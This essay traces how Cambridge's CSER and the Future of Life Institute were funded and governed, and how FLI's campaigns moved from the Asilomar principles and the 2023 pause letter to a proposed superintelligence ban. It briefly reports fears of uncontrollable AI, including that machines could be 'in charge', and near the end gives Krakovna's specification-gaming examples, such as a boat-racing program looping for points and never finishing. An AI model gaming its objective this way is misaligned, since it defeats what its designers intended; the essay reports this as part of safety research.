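The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) summarises its $1 million grant to CSER. CSER said that FLI's support allowed it to offer its next director a five-year post, and that it could not otherwise have recruited a director of that calibre. CSER's founders had wanted to win money from people with no ties to them, but ten years later the centre relied on an organisation that Tallinn had co-founded to help it make this appointment.

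In May 2023, CSER announced that its director would be Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University who had run a research programme on threats to the planet (CSER, 2023). He started in July and stayed about a year and a half before Columbia offered him a senior post in charge of its AI initiatives.

The terms for his successor were much worse. CSER's November 2024 advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered an initial one-year term, part-time if the candidate preferred. During that year the centre would make the case for a permanent directorship, "conditional on the success" of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. Twelve years after CSER was announced, its new director would still have to raise money and lead its efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

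S. M. Amadae, a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. She studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She had already written about AI and nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin, CSER's first full-time researcher. She was still director in June 2026, beyond the initial year.

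The one-year taught master's degree began that autumn. *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*, a notice from C2D3, Cambridge's data-science centre, shows that CSER was still looking for academics to supervise the students shortly before term started. Cambridge also offers a doctoral course connected with CSER. Students bring in fees every year regardless of donations, and a university finds it harder to close a centre while students are partway through a degree.

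The course also changes the founders' plan. In 2015 Price expected researchers to come to CSER from established disciplines and return to them afterwards, but graduates of the new course will have a degree in global risk itself. The subject will have become a profession of its own if employers value that degree, but if they do not, graduates will face the career problem that Price was trying to spare his researchers.

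Most of the jobs are still temporary. In the summer of 2026 CSER advertised two fixed-term posts, one for a researcher on environmental catastrophe and one for someone to help teach the master's course. The University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) gave the salary for the teaching post as £35,608 to £46,049.

CSER is no longer housed in a humanities centre. Since November 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with CFI and a third centre, for "human-inspired" AI. To explain the reorganisation, the university warned at the institute's launch that the worst results of new technologies "could be existential". Price had worried in 2012 that scientists would find such talk flaky.

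### Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

Cambridge's continued support for CSER is notable because the University of Oxford closed CSER's older partner, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), on 16 April 2024, after more than 18 years.

FHI had money and recognition. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on hiring. Bostrom had won the kind of European Research Council grant that CSER failed to get, and *Superintelligence* was one of the most widely read books in the field. None of this protected the institute, because it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and fundraising. In its farewell statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty and said the faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late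 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

Oxford said little about its reasons, so the public account comes mostly from the institute's side. Bostrom's reputation suffered in January 2023, when he apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier. A simpler explanation is that the institute and the faculty had little need of each other. Bostrom's staff did not have to teach and felt little pressure to publish in journals, so few philosophers or students at Oxford would lose anything if the institute closed.

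CSER has more to offer its university. It teaches, many of its researchers publish in ordinary journals, and it shares a host with two other centres whose interests overlap with its own. These things protect it, but a centre that has to fill a master's course and satisfy examiners and heads of school has less time for the strange questions that FHI was free to ask. CSER's position could also weaken quickly if too few students enrolled.

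### FLI at Asilomar

For two years after the 2015 grants, FLI continued to bring people together. In January 2017 it hosted leading AI researchers at Asilomar, the California conference centre where the AAAI panel had dismissed fears of an intelligence explosion eight years earlier. They drafted principles for developing AI and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were among the signatories.

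The Asilomar principles went well beyond the open letter of 2015, which had not mentioned superintelligence. They called for strict safety and control measures on any system that could improve itself, and for developers to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety in a race. They also recommended planning carefully for advanced AI because it might profoundly change the history of life on Earth. But these promises were unenforceable, and the people who had made them were soon racing each other to develop AI.

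FLI was meanwhile learning to campaign. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that hunt down and kill people, and the next year it organised a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which Musk and DeepMind's three founders signed. It also rallied scientists behind the treaty to ban nuclear weapons. FLI could demand bans and keep its friends in the AI industry as long as the bans covered things those friends did not want to sell.

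### Buterin's gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency with a reported value of $665.8 million, more than 66 times Musk's gift of 2015. FLI may have had less than that to spend, because selling such a holding can lower its price. In July 2021 FLI announced a new $25 million programme of grants, over three times the size of its first round.

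The gift also meant that FLI could lose other donors and still pay its staff. An organisation that raises its budget every year has to consider how its next statement will look to donors, some of whom may own shares in AI companies or have friends who run them.

The Future of Life Institute had no paid staff when it launched. In March 2026, its *Our people* page listed 34 staff, of whom 20 worked on policy and only one had the title of grants manager. The policy team included a litigation strategist and an organiser for labour unions, and another staff member dealt with religious groups. Richard Mallah, who had helped to draft the research agenda as a volunteer, was now the institute's principal AI safety strategist.

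### The letter asking for a pause

FLI broke with the leading companies in March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a language model much more capable than its predecessors. In an open letter, FLI asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

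The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It repeated the Asilomar principle about a profound change in the history of life and said nobody was planning with the care this called for. FLI thereby accused the industry of ignoring a standard that many of the industry's own researchers had endorsed.

Bengio, Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the heads of a few smaller AI companies signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No major developer paused, as Musk had predicted. He was setting up an AI company, xAI, at the time.

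Several critics were researchers whose work the letter cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had co-written a paper on the harms of large language models and objected to FLI's use of it. Mitchell argued that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story about AI that suited FLI's supporters. In her view, "ignoring active harms right now" was a privilege some people did not have. Her criticism resembled the AAAI panel's fear in 2009 and Kemp and Cremer's complaint that a few people's values had shaped the whole field.

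Mitchell was right about the letter's priorities, because six months without a more powerful model would have done nothing about the harms that existing models were already causing. FLI could reply that the letter also warned about propaganda and lost jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed because of dangers like these rather than fear of extinction.

Others doubted the remedy. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed although he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. The letter never explained why six months would be enough for work that FLI's grantees had been doing for eight years. Its main effect was on public debate. That October, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited FLI to discuss regulation with senators. FLI had already lobbied successfully for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems like GPT-4.

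### From a pause to a ban

In October 2025 FLI published a much shorter and more radical document, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Frank Wilczek, who had proposed FLI's first newspaper article in 2014.

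Aguirre gave two main reasons. He thought superintelligence might arrive in as little as one or two years, and that once it existed, machines would be in charge. When he and his friends started FLI, AGI had seemed decades or even centuries away, and their plan to fund university research depended on that time. A doctoral student needs about five years to finish a thesis. If Aguirre's new forecast was right, a grant competition like the one in 2015 would produce most of its results too late.

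FLI also no longer trusted companies to restrain themselves, because they had kept racing after signing principles against it and had ignored the request for a pause. In 2015 FLI had needed AI researchers to make its concern respectable. By 2025 Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, were making the case themselves, and FLI could do without the companies' goodwill.

The third argument was about consent. In a poll that FLI released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The wording made it easy to agree, since few people would favour building something uncontrollable. But the 5 per cent figure suggests that the companies' hurry had very little public support.

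In March 2026 FLI organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which added ordinary political demands to the ban. Companies would have to test consumer AI products for safety before releasing them, and executives could face criminal charges for catastrophic harm. The declaration also opposed the concentration of power and promised to protect human liberty. Its supporters included Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, who disagree on most other issues. More than a million people had signed it by September, roughly a hundred times as many as signed FLI's much milder 2015 letter.

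By December 2026 the Future of Life Institute was using the slogan "Fighting for a human future", publicising an assembly of its allies in Washington, and publishing an index that grades AI companies on safety. Yet in March its staff page still carried an old paragraph, according to which the way to a safer future was "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research.

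### Would a ban work?

The 2025 statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. AI researchers have disagreed about this danger since at least 2009, and a few determined sceptics on either side could prevent a consensus indefinitely, so the ban might be permanent whatever its wording. FLI's supporters can answer that drug companies also have to satisfy regulators before they sell a medicine. That comparison is only partly helpful, because a company can first test a drug on a few volunteers, whereas nobody knows how to test a superintelligence on a small scale.

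A second objection is that a country that stopped alone would hand the lead to one that did not. FLI therefore needs an agreement between governments, with some means of checking that everyone complies. It can reasonably argue that such checks are possible, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could look for both. FLI employs people to work on this problem. But programmers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so the inspectors' job would get harder every year.

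FLI does not propose to stop AI in general, but some people fear that a ban would cause deaths by delaying cures for diseases. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommended building powerful tools for particular purposes and avoiding systems that are at once highly intelligent, general and autonomous. Tallinn had suggested something similar before CSER existed. This line is hard to draw because companies have found that general systems are often the best at particular jobs too.

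Politicians had begun to make the same demand by late 2026. On 24 September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for restraint in the race to superintelligence, but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". In November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that superintelligence was arriving. FLI had helped put a ban on the political agenda, but AI companies' statements about their own progress probably frightened more people than any open letter.

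### Who can overrule the founders

CSER could not have changed course in this way. Its researchers work on what grants will pay for and reviewers will accept, they hold different opinions, and no director could commit them all to a campaign. This arrangement makes the centre slow and partly explains its drift towards research on waterbirds, but it also means that outsiders regularly check the work.

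FLI answers to its board, which in March 2026 consisted of its five founders. They could adopt a new policy by agreeing among themselves, and after Buterin's gift even donors had little influence over them. This freedom was extremely valuable if they are right about superintelligence, because a slower organisation would still have been seeking permission, but it also means that hardly anyone inside FLI could stop them if they are wrong.

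One episode showed the weakness of this arrangement. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI learned of the newspaper's positions only during its checks, some months after making the offer, and revoked the grant at once. A public research council would have checked who the applicants were before offering them anything. By this account, FLI did so only afterwards, though its checks stopped the grant before any money was paid.

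### Where the founders stand

Price has retired from his Cambridge chair. Rees remained involved with CSER and spoke at the launch of its new host institute in November 2023, where he said, much as he had in 2012, that technological progress brings both risks and opportunities.

Aguirre is FLI's president and chief executive, and Tegmark chairs the board. Chita-Tegmark, who went on to do research at Tufts University, is its secretary.

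Krakovna sits on the same board while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. She is known for collecting examples of systems that do what their designers literally asked for but not what the designers wanted. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets for points, and never finished the race. The 2015 research agenda had illustrated this problem with an imaginary vacuum cleaner, but by the time of her collection there were dozens of real cases. Her two roles are awkward to combine because FLI wants to forbid something her employer hopes to build, but they also give FLI's board a member who knows from daily work what these systems can do.

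Tallinn has the most complicated position. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. He has defended such investments by arguing that the companies would find the money elsewhere, and that investing gives people who worry about AI some influence over them. He may be right about influence, but his money also helped Anthropic join the race that FLI's letter condemned two years later. Tallinn signed that letter and still helps govern FLI, though he would probably lose a great deal of money if governments agreed to its main demand.
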